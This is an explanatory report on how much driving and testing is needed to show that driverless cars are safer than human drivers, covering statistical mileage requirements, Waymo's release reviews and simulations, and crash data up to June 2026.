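All the figures assume 95 percent confidence. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes many miles because a count of rare events varies by chance. If a fleet records x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of x. That margin falls to 20 percent of the count only when x reaches (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

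Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20 percent improvement over human drivers would take about 5 billion or about 11 billion miles, depending on the test's statistical power, which is the chance that a fleet that really is better will pass. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a fleet 20 percent better would cause about 43. Chance would push the better fleet's count too high to pass about half the time, so the power is 50 percent. Raising it to 80 percent takes about 11 billion miles, the figure in the table. A test with low power is more likely to keep a safer fleet off the road while people continue to die in ordinary crashes.

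### Commoner outcomes and larger gaps

The distance needed to show an improvement depends on the human rate H and on A, the fraction by which the fleet is better:

n = (1 − A) × (z₁ + z₂)² / (A² × H)

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power or zero for 50 percent power.

The number of miles needed is inversely proportional to how often the outcome being counted occurs, so a test that counts a more common outcome can be shorter. Reported injuries are about 71 times as common as deaths, so a test that counts injuries needs about 1/71 as many miles.

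The size of the improvement, A, matters even more because it is squared in the formula. Showing a 5 percent improvement in the death rate takes 215 billion miles, a 20 percent improvement 11 billion, and a 50 percent improvement 1.1 billion.

At 80 percent, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The formula relies on the normal distribution, which is a good approximation only when a fleet records more than about 30 events. Human drivers would cause fewer than two deaths in 177 million miles.

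With so few events, the tester has to use exact Poisson probabilities. If μ is the expected number of deaths, the chance of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The tester then looks for a distance and a maximum number of deaths such that a fleet no better than human drivers would pass at most 5 percent of the time, and a fleet 80 percent better would pass at least 80 percent of the time.

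| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance that a fleet 80% better passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 87% |

The exact answer is 578 million miles, more than three times the approximate answer. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals for the crash rates on its safety website, which shows no serious-injury crashes in some cities.

Counting injuries or minor crashes instead of deaths requires fewer miles but weakens the conclusion, because a fleet could be much better than people at avoiding minor crashes and only slightly better at avoiding fatal ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made a similar objection to takeover counts, arguing that the link between near-accidents and accidents probably doesn't hold in difficult, rare cases. Human crash rates are also less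 certain for minor crashes, because drivers often do not report them. Kalra and Paddock cited an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, which would halve the miles needed for the zero-failure test.

### Proof before launch

A hundred cars would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) announced in March that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover the same distance in about 69 weeks. But Waymo could run a fleet that large because it was already carrying passengers without drivers, so in practice a company has to launch its service before it can gather the miles that would justify the launch.

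A company could run thousands of test cars with safety drivers, but it would have to pay all the drivers, and they would prevent many of the crashes the company is trying to count. Engineers would then have to estimate what the car would have done on its own.

*Certified Control* (2021) compares the 20 million miles that Waymo claimed by around the time of its public launch with the 275 million that RAND's test requires. Even with no deaths and no help from safety drivers, those 20 million miles would have ruled out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo's rider-only total reached 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026, nearly six years after the service opened to the public. That is less than a week's driving short of RAND's figure, but the test also requires that nobody died in those miles, which the total alone doesn't show.

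Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called RAND's 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list in December 2025. He correctly calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that the RAND study was about whether to allow mass use at all. He compared this with airliners, most of which turn out to be safe over decades of flying. The hard problem for the regulator is to tell, before a new type enters service, whether it will be one of the unsafe ones.

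Companies get around the problem by expanding in stages, which reliability researchers call "confidence bootstrapping." A small early fleet limits the harm if the car is worse than expected, and its miles without incident justify a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarizes a statistical method that Bishop and colleagues developed for this. Bishop's group considers the practice inevitable, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025).

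A simple calculation shows why the stages should be small. If a tester initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after n miles without a failure, the chance of driving m more without one is about n / (n + m). After 20 million miles without a failure, a fleet has a 91 percent chance of driving the next 2 million without one, but only a 50 percent chance of driving the next 20 million without one.

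### What the company knows beforehand

RAND's calculation treats the car as a sealed box about which nobody knows anything except its mileage. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, added prior knowledge in a deliberately cautious way. The developer makes only one claim before road testing: a confidence θ that the car's death rate is no worse than some ambitious target ε. The method then assumes the least favorable possibility consistent with that claim, in which the car either just meets the target or is just worse than human drivers, whose rate is p. For a run without deaths, their result reduces to

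n = ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (p − ε)

Their example sets the target at a hundredth of the human death rate. A developer who starts out 90 percent confident of having met that target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. A developer who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million, and one who starts out 50 percent confident needs 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

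Prior knowledge can cut the required driving by three-quarters, but it requires starting with 90 percent confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people, which is a very strong claim. The evidence for it has to come from sources other than road driving, such as simulation or checks on simple backup systems that can stop the car. RAND's 95 percent confidence means that a car worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean run, whereas Zhao's confidence is the probability that the car meets the limit, given the miles and the prior claim.

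### Which human drivers

A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, and RAND used the national average for 2013. The required miles are inversely proportional to the benchmark rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the national rate at 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, and also estimates rates by state. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02, while *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the nonprofit National Safety Council, gives 1.12.

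| Benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 (used by RAND) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| United States, 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| United States, first half of 2026 (NHTSA) | 1.02 | 294 million |
| United States, first half of 2026 (NSC) | 1.12 | 267 million |
| Minnesota, first quarter of 2026 | 0.47 | 637 million |
| Mississippi, first quarter of 2026 | 1.60 | 187 million |

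A single quarter's figure for one state is noisy (Mississippi's rate was 1.25 a year earlier), but the differences between places are large and real. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the kinds of city streets where it operates, weighted toward the areas where its cars drive most. Those human drivers have 0.10 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. To show that it is no worse than human drivers on this measure, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a crash in Phoenix, but only 7.7 million in San Francisco.

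National averages also include motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding them lowers the human death rate and raises the number of miles required. The human rate has also fallen over time; in the US it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk conditions. He adds that risk can shift from one group of road users to another even when the average looks good.

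### Miles that are not independent

The formulas treat each mile as a separate trial, but cars running the same software can fail together, as seven Waymo cars did at the Bay Area freeway closures in May 2026. If failures always came in groups of seven, each group would occur a seventh as often as single failures at the same overall rate. The cars would have to drive seven times as far without a failure to give the same confidence, or 21 / F miles instead of 3 / F. Fatal crashes are unlikely to happen in groups of seven, but a shared software fault could still cause several of them.

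Driving the same routes repeatedly also weakens the evidence. A million miles on quiet, familiar streets add as much to the total as any other million, but they are little evidence of how a car handles a crowded junction.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out what testers can conclude when test results may be correlated. Each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a reliability claim. In some cases, though, a run without any failure gives less confidence than a run with a few, because the clean run may be one long streak of correlated successes, while a few scattered failures suggest that failures do not cluster.

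### Whether old miles still count

RAND's figures also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing its software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, who were proposing a formal set of driving rules as an alternative to proof by mileage, argued that changing one line of the planning software meant starting again, because nobody could know whether the change had introduced a new failure. They wanted a car 1,000 times safer than human drivers and estimated that proving this would take 30 billion miles. That estimate is too low even for their own target, because they divided one by the target rate. Reaching 95 percent confidence requires dividing three by that rate, which gives 90 billion miles.

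*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly argues that data from an old version of machine-learned software probably cannot support a claim about a new one, because engineers cannot explain how such software reaches its decisions.

Zhao and colleagues described a case in which miles driven with earlier software might still count as evidence of safety. If a simple backup system prevents most serious crashes and stays the same between releases, the car's reliability could stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They offered this only as a first approximation, because new driving software also changes the situations that the backup has to handle.

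*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives partial credit for miles driven under earlier conditions. In its example, a car has driven in a city through the winter and will drive there in summer with the same software. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand driving scenarios without a failure in winter replace only about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

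Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results that apply even when the car has changed, but those results assume the change was an improvement. That assumption can be wrong, as it was with Waymo's August 2025 software release, which caused the school bus violations.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, approached the question as an insurer would, since insurers have to set a price even when a new software release has almost no record. Jang's model starts from a shared crash rate and lets each city and each release deviate from it. When releases have similar crash records, an old release's miles count more toward the estimate for a new one. Jang fitted the model to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. Each city's own record received a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, and the rest of the estimate came from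 pooled data. This is a sensible way to price claims, but most of those crashes were minor, and the model cannot show that a new release will rarely kill anyone.

If miles driven on earlier software don't count, there is time to test a new release on injuries but not on deaths. About 8 million miles would be enough to show that a fleet with 80 percent fewer injuries than human drivers is better than they are, provided it had no more than two injuries in those miles. At 4 million miles a week, that takes two weeks. The same test for deaths needs 578 million miles, or 144 weeks, and Waymo's school bus and freeway problems alone involved three releases within 43 weeks. Even the two-week test would have missed the school bus fault, because Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

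## How companies decided to take the driver out

When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, its cars had covered 74,000 miles with no human driver, about as far as an average American drives in six years. Fatal crashes are so rare that a test fleet can't drive enough miles to prove it is safe, so Waymo relied mostly on evidence from simulation and from driving with a safety driver. A board of Waymo executives judged whether the evidence was enough.

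*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decided to take the driver out. Waymo published the paper after the launch, later the same month, although its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) places the paper before the launch.

### Hazards, closed tracks and simulation

The work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the car could cause harm before they build or change it. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its possible causes, while failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a failed part to its effects. Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed, so Waymo adds system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions between parts. The school bus violations of 2025 came from such an interaction between an older feature and a new software release.

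Each hazard leads to a requirement, which leads to a test. In an ordinary car, the driver can still steer or brake when a powered system fails. A driverless car has no such backup, so Waymo specified duplicate steering and braking actuators and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. After a total failure the car brakes where it is, and after a milder one it drives to a side street and parks.

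Waymo then tests on closed tracks. Waymo (2017) reported running more than 20,000 scenario tests at its private track by the time it first removed the driver in Phoenix. Engineers also use track tests to check the simulator, for example by braking a real car hard and checking that the simulated car stops in the same way.

Waymo does most of its test driving in simulation. In its safety report, Waymo (2020) counted more than 15 billion simulated miles, about 750 for every mile on public roads. Engineers build some scenes from road or track recordings and invent others. One large set covers emergencies that other people cause, such as a driver running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 such scenes for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48 percent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo groups similar scenes and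 compares the software's performance on each group with that of a model of an attentive human driver. To check that the set covers what happens on real streets, engineers compared it with the crashes that would probably have happened if safety drivers had not taken over.

### Miles with a safety driver

Because safety drivers prevent crashes, Waymo simulates the few seconds after a takeover to estimate what the car would have done alone.

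*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and sensor readings at the moment of the takeover, and runs the software version that was driving at the time. Engineers check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user. An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a crash, because the other road users were reacting to the safety driver. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk when the safety driver kept going. The car behind never had to brake, so in the simulation its recorded path runs into the back of the Waymo car. In such cases, engineers replace the recorded path with a model of human reactions. If the two still collide, they estimate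 the severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019. In simulations of what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over, there were 29 contacts. Fewer than one takeover in a thousand would have ended in contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. Schwall and colleagues also counted 18 real contacts, including one during the 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car. Of the 47 real and simulated contacts, three real and five simulated ones were severe enough to set off an airbag, and none would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

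The absence of serious injuries is weak evidence. Human drivers in the parts of Phoenix where Waymo operates have about one crash involving a serious injury or death per 10 million miles, so they would have had about 0.6 such crashes over this distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have had a 54 percent chance of having none. The mix of crashes is somewhat more informative. Waymo's cars never left the road or struck a fixed object, while human drivers would have had about two reported crashes of that type at national rates.

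### The review before each release

Every new software version, vehicle type or major expansion of the operating area needs its own approval. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. Several compare the software with a target, such as predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, or how often cars get stranded. Others concern whether a process is complete, such as whether engineers have dealt with every safety bug in scope. The criterion for high-severity risk includes the rate at which engineers are still discovering new kinds of dangerous scene, which is close to what the Good-Turing count measures.

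The employee responsible for each method reports on it. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and the Safety Board, made up of executives, decides. Waymo doesn't combine the results with a formula, because it has no way to put such different risks on one numerical scale. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues write that this has happened.

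The board also sets which weather and roads a release covers, the maximum miles the fleet may drive, how those miles are divided among cities, and how quickly the software spreads through the fleet. A gradual rollout limits harm from a fault that the tests missed, if someone notices it in time. The release behind the 2025 school bus violations had already reached most of the fleet when Waymo detected the first violation, so a gradual rollout could no longer help. Compliance with road rules was already one of the twelve criteria.

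### Three years in Phoenix

Waymo removed the driver in stages, much as drug trials move from a few volunteers to larger groups.

| Stage in the Phoenix area | Start | Time to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Minivans drive in Chandler with safety drivers | 2016 | 4 to 15 months |
| Invited riders travel with a safety driver | April 2017 | 6 months |
| Nobody sits in the driver's seat; employees ride | Mid-October 2017 | At most 14 months |
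| Some invited riders travel without a safety driver | By December 2018 | At least 6 months |
| A few hundred invited riders travel without a safety driver | Summer 2019 | About 15 months |
| The public can travel without a safety driver | 8 October 2020 | |

The first two dates come from Korosec (2017), *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads* dates the first driverless trips in Arizona to mid-October 2017, about three weeks before Waymo announced them. Brasuell (2017), in *Waymo Announces Self-Driving Car Breakthrough*, reports that company technicians were already hailing the cars by then.

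In that announcement, Waymo promised that members of the public would ride in the driverless cars within "the next few months". Waymo (2018) reported in December 2018 that some invited riders had done so, but the paid service it launched that month still carried safety drivers. According to The Star (2020), a group of a few hundred people took driverless rides in the summer of 2019. These riders signed agreements not to discuss their experience in public.

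The driverless part of the service remained small. In early 2020 Waymo provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent, or 50 to 200, were driverless. In March the company paused all passenger trips except the driverless ones because of the pandemic, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). When Waymo opened the driverless service to everyone in October, it cut the service area from about 100 square miles to about 50. Waymo (2020) explained that rides with safety drivers would return only after it had fitted barriers between the front and back seats. The pandemic may have made removing the driver more attractive, since the driver could infect the passenger.

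Waymo first ran cars with an empty driver's seat in Chandler in October 2017 and opened its driverless service to the public just under three years later. That gap makes up most of the five years between the Austin trip of 2015 and the public opening. Engineers were still improving the software, so caution doesn't explain all of the delay. But the cars could already make driverless trips at the start of that period, and the rest of the time went into making Waymo confident enough to offer those trips to anyone.

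Even then it expanded slowly. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* dates that milestone to January 2023, 27 months after the public opening.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo published two studies of how its car would have handled real fatal crashes. Both came out after the service opened to the public, so outsiders could not have used them to judge the decision to remove the driver. However, Waymo was already testing its software against a simulated human driver by 2020.

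For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) collected records of every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They kept the 72 that they could reconstruct and that involved a passenger vehicle in the first collision. They used the records to work out how each vehicle had moved before impact, then replaced one driver at a time with the simulated Waymo car and reran the scene, for a total of 91 simulations.

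In 52 of these simulations, the Waymo car replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. That result was nearly guaranteed. In one example from Waymo (2021), the original driver was speeding and ran a red light, and the simulated car did neither.

The other 39 simulations were a harder test because the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided the crash in 82 percent of them and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10 percent. The outcome was largely unchanged in the remaining 8 percent, where another vehicle always hit the Waymo car from behind.

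Many of the original drivers were impaired, so beating them is a low bar. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) set a higher one with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). It represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which no human does all the time. The model's reaction time depends on how the situation develops, since people respond faster to some dangers than to others. It also starts each scene with the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison covers only the emergency maneuver and not the careful driving beforehand.

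Only 16 of the 39 scenes reached the point where the car had to brake or swerve urgently.

| Result in 16 emergencies | Waymo car | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The car was hit from behind in three of them, and the other 20 never became emergencies because the Waymo car's ordinary driving kept it out of them. Its ordinary driving prevented more crashes than its quick reactions did. A lead of two crashes out of 16 is too small to be strong evidence, although the Waymo car also had the lower injury risk in all 16 scenes.

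Each scene ran only once, with no allowance for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the car's performance. A larger limitation is that people caused all 72 crashes, so the set includes none that only a computer would cause. Scanlon and colleagues warned in the first study that their crashes might not represent those a widely deployed driverless car would have.

### Remote assistance

Removing the safety driver would mean little if someone in an office had to do the same job. In the 2020 account by Webb and colleagues, the software contacts remote staff when it meets something unexpected. They can confirm what the sensors have detected, add information about the surroundings, or direct the car to pull over and stop, but they can't steer, accelerate or brake it. The software does all the driving, and Webb and colleagues say it never depends on staff for anything urgent or critical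 to safety.

The January 2026 incident in Austin makes the second half of that claim hard to accept. The car's question about the school bus was not urgent, since the car had already stopped. But after getting the wrong answer, it drove past the bus while children were boarding. Waymo has since expanded what remote staff can do, as part of its June 2026 recall over construction zones.

Waymo needs far fewer remote staff than it has cars. At the California fleet's rate of about 4 requests per 100 rides, 500,000 rides a week would produce about 20,000 requests, or two a minute. If each took three minutes, about six people would be busy on average, for a fleet of nearly 4,000 cars. The number on duty has to be larger because requests don't arrive evenly. A storm or power cut can cause hundreds of cars to need help at once, and a staff sized for the average would leave many of them stopped in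 the road.

### The safety case and who checks it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) presents Waymo's version, which takes the form of a tree. The top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk on Phoenix streets. A claim below it could be that the car handles other people's mistakes at least as well as an attentive driver. That claim depends on the test scenes matching the emergencies that occur in Phoenix, and on the simulated brakes behaving like real ones, for which the track tests are evidence. Reviewers look for anything that would make a claim false, such as a common kind of emergency missing from the scenes.

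UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. Underwriters Laboratories, a product safety organization, produced it with the company Edge Case Research, and it covers vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. According to Webb and colleagues, it calls for a documented argument that the vehicle is "acceptably safe" but does not prescribe a design or safety method. This lets one standard fit very different cars, but it also lets the maker choose much of the evidence.

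Waymo is open to the objection that it assesses its own safety. It responds that the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests. Certified safety experts lead the writing, the owners of each method check that the case describes their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. However, Favarò and colleagues describe these reviewers as internal to the company, and the Safety Board that approves a release consists of the executives responsible for the business.

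After launch, outsiders can check the result against the cars' crash record only if the company also publishes its mileage. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

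### The Michigan test

Researchers at the University of Michigan have proposed that a third party test self-driving cars before they enter widespread use. The first part of their study set out the method. The second, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied it to Autoware Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system.

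The first test resembles a driving license exam. It covers 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and merging into a roundabout. The team generated dozens of cases for each skill and graded their difficulty by how hard the car would have to brake compared with what human drivers do in the same situation. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant the car failed the skill.

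Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It followed other cars safely and yielded to pedestrians at crosswalks. But it hit 79 percent of pedestrians who crossed elsewhere, and it collided in 71 percent of cases where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. The pass mark was strict, and two of the eight failures involved collisions in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

The second test estimates a crash rate without billions of miles of driving. Autoware drives whole trips in simulated traffic, in which the other drivers behave dangerously much more often than in real life. The raw result would exaggerate the danger, so the researchers correct it by importance sampling:

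crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × pᵢ / qᵢ

Here n is the number of trips, cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability of that trip's events in ordinary traffic, and qᵢ is their probability in the altered traffic. If the simulator makes a dangerous lane change 1,000 times more common, each crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In simulation, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers in the area, who crash about once every 330,000 miles. To check the simulator, the team ran it with only simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with a real rate of 3.00.

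Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems. They did not test Waymo, so the factor of 1,000 does not apply to the cars that carry passengers. Their results do show that testers can expose a bad system quickly without knowing how its software works. The simulated trips also revealed faults that no one was looking for, such as unexpected stops at certain roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. On a real track, a Tesla running the company's driver-assistance software passed both of the team's skill tests.

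Liu and colleagues consider UL 4600 and similar standards inadequate for Levels 4 and 5, partly because they rely on fixed scenarios while modern driving software can behave differently each time. That criticism fits crash-test ratings better than UL 4600, under which a company makes a safety argument and could cite the Michigan results as evidence. UL 4600 and the Michigan test would work better together, because the test would provide a number that the company did not produce.

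### Blind spots and private thresholds

A simulator can test only the situations that someone put into it, and it can get even those wrong. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compared simulated drivers with recordings of real crashes. The real drivers braked harder as a collision approached, while the simulated drivers from two rival crash generators mostly kept accelerating. Both generators are separate from Waymo's simulator, but the result shows that a simulated crash can look plausible and still misrepresent what people do.

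Webb and colleagues concede that nobody can test every scenario, so they combine methods. Road driving supplies scenes that engineers did not imagine, and a gradual rollout limits the harm from faults that testing misses. These methods still missed some serious faults. Three of Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 concerned school buses, flooded lanes and construction zones, where a car can do something dangerous without hitting anything. Test scenes drawn from crashes and near-crashes would include few such situations.

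The passing thresholds are harder to defend. In 2020 Webb and colleagues described Waymo's specific test scenes and metrics as proprietary, and in 2025 Favarò and colleagues left numerical targets out of their twelve criteria, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Regulators abroad haven't settled the matter either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the United Nations and European Union rules for automated driving both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human performance as the baseline, but that the UN rule doesn't tie the baseline to the car's operating area.

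Without an agreed measure, companies' targets might not be comparable, but that doesn't explain why Waymo withholds its own. The company says crash data collected after launch confirm the predictions it made before approving each release. If it published a predicted crash rate with every release, anyone could compare that rate with the later data.

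## What the crash record shows after launch

Waymo publishes the crash rates it records after a release, but not the rates it predicts beforehand. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Researchers working for insurers have reached similar figures by other methods. Waymo's comparison covers city streets, and the record is still too short to show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Other operators publish too little for outsiders to calculate a reliable crash rate.

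### Federal reports, police records and insurance claims

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. For driverless cars, companies must report crashes on public roads if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. They have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if their car was the only vehicle in the crash, or if their car struck something else. Before June 2025 the rule was broader, and companies reported contacts as slight as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot.

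NHTSA uses the crash reports to spot defects. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the reporting order an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison. Some commenters asked the agency to collect mileage and require independent verification. NHTSA declined, arguing that both would add to companies' paperwork and that verification would delay the reports. The reports still omit mileage and fleet size, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

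Data on human drivers come mostly from police records, which leave out many crashes. Drivers must report damage above $1,000 in California and Texas and above $300 in Arizona, according to *Rise of the machines* (2026) by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS. Many drivers don't report crashes even when required, and NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Comparing federal reports on driverless cars directly with police records would therefore make the cars look worse than they are. For a fair comparison, researchers have to remove the trivial driverless crashes or add the missing human ones.

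Insurance claims are a third source. A claim is a request for money, so it doesn't depend on how the company or the police described the crash. But insurers rarely publish claims data, and people often don't file claims for minor damage.

Comparisons also go wrong when they confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, the 5.9 million police-reported crashes nationwide in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars was in, so the right benchmark is 3.3. Measured against 1.9, a fleet that drove exactly like the average human would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

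### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from its federal reports and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 percent that go unreported, but doesn't adjust the other human rates.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
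| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes over this distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,024. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

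The advantage has also held as the fleet grew. Waymo had driven about 170 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, when it reported the same 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. It then drove another 100 million miles in six months.

The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
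| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The biggest reductions are in crashes that a driver can usually prevent alone, such as leaving the road or running a red light. The smallest is in rear-end crashes, where a car can do little about a driver who fails to stop behind it. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

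### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected and a reduction of 94.82 percent, which implies 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Two of the actual crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

Chance could easily turn a true average of five into three, or an average of two. An exact 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of averages that fit a count of three. Its upper end is the average μ at which a fleet would have three or fewer crashes 2.5 percent of the time:

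e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

The solution is μ = 8.77, the upper end of the interval. The lower end is 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would happen 2.5 percent of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, this gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 0.21. Dividing 0.62 and 8.77 by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate puts the reduction between 85 and 99 percent. The interval treats the human rate as exact, which is reasonable because that rate is based on billions of miles.

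The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo's table shows a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a 15 percent chance of having none.

### Two checks from the insurance industry

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with the federal reports from every company for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the system was off, the car wasn't on a public road or the incident didn't amount to a crash. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They counted doubtful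 cases as reportable, which makes the driverless cars' record look worse.

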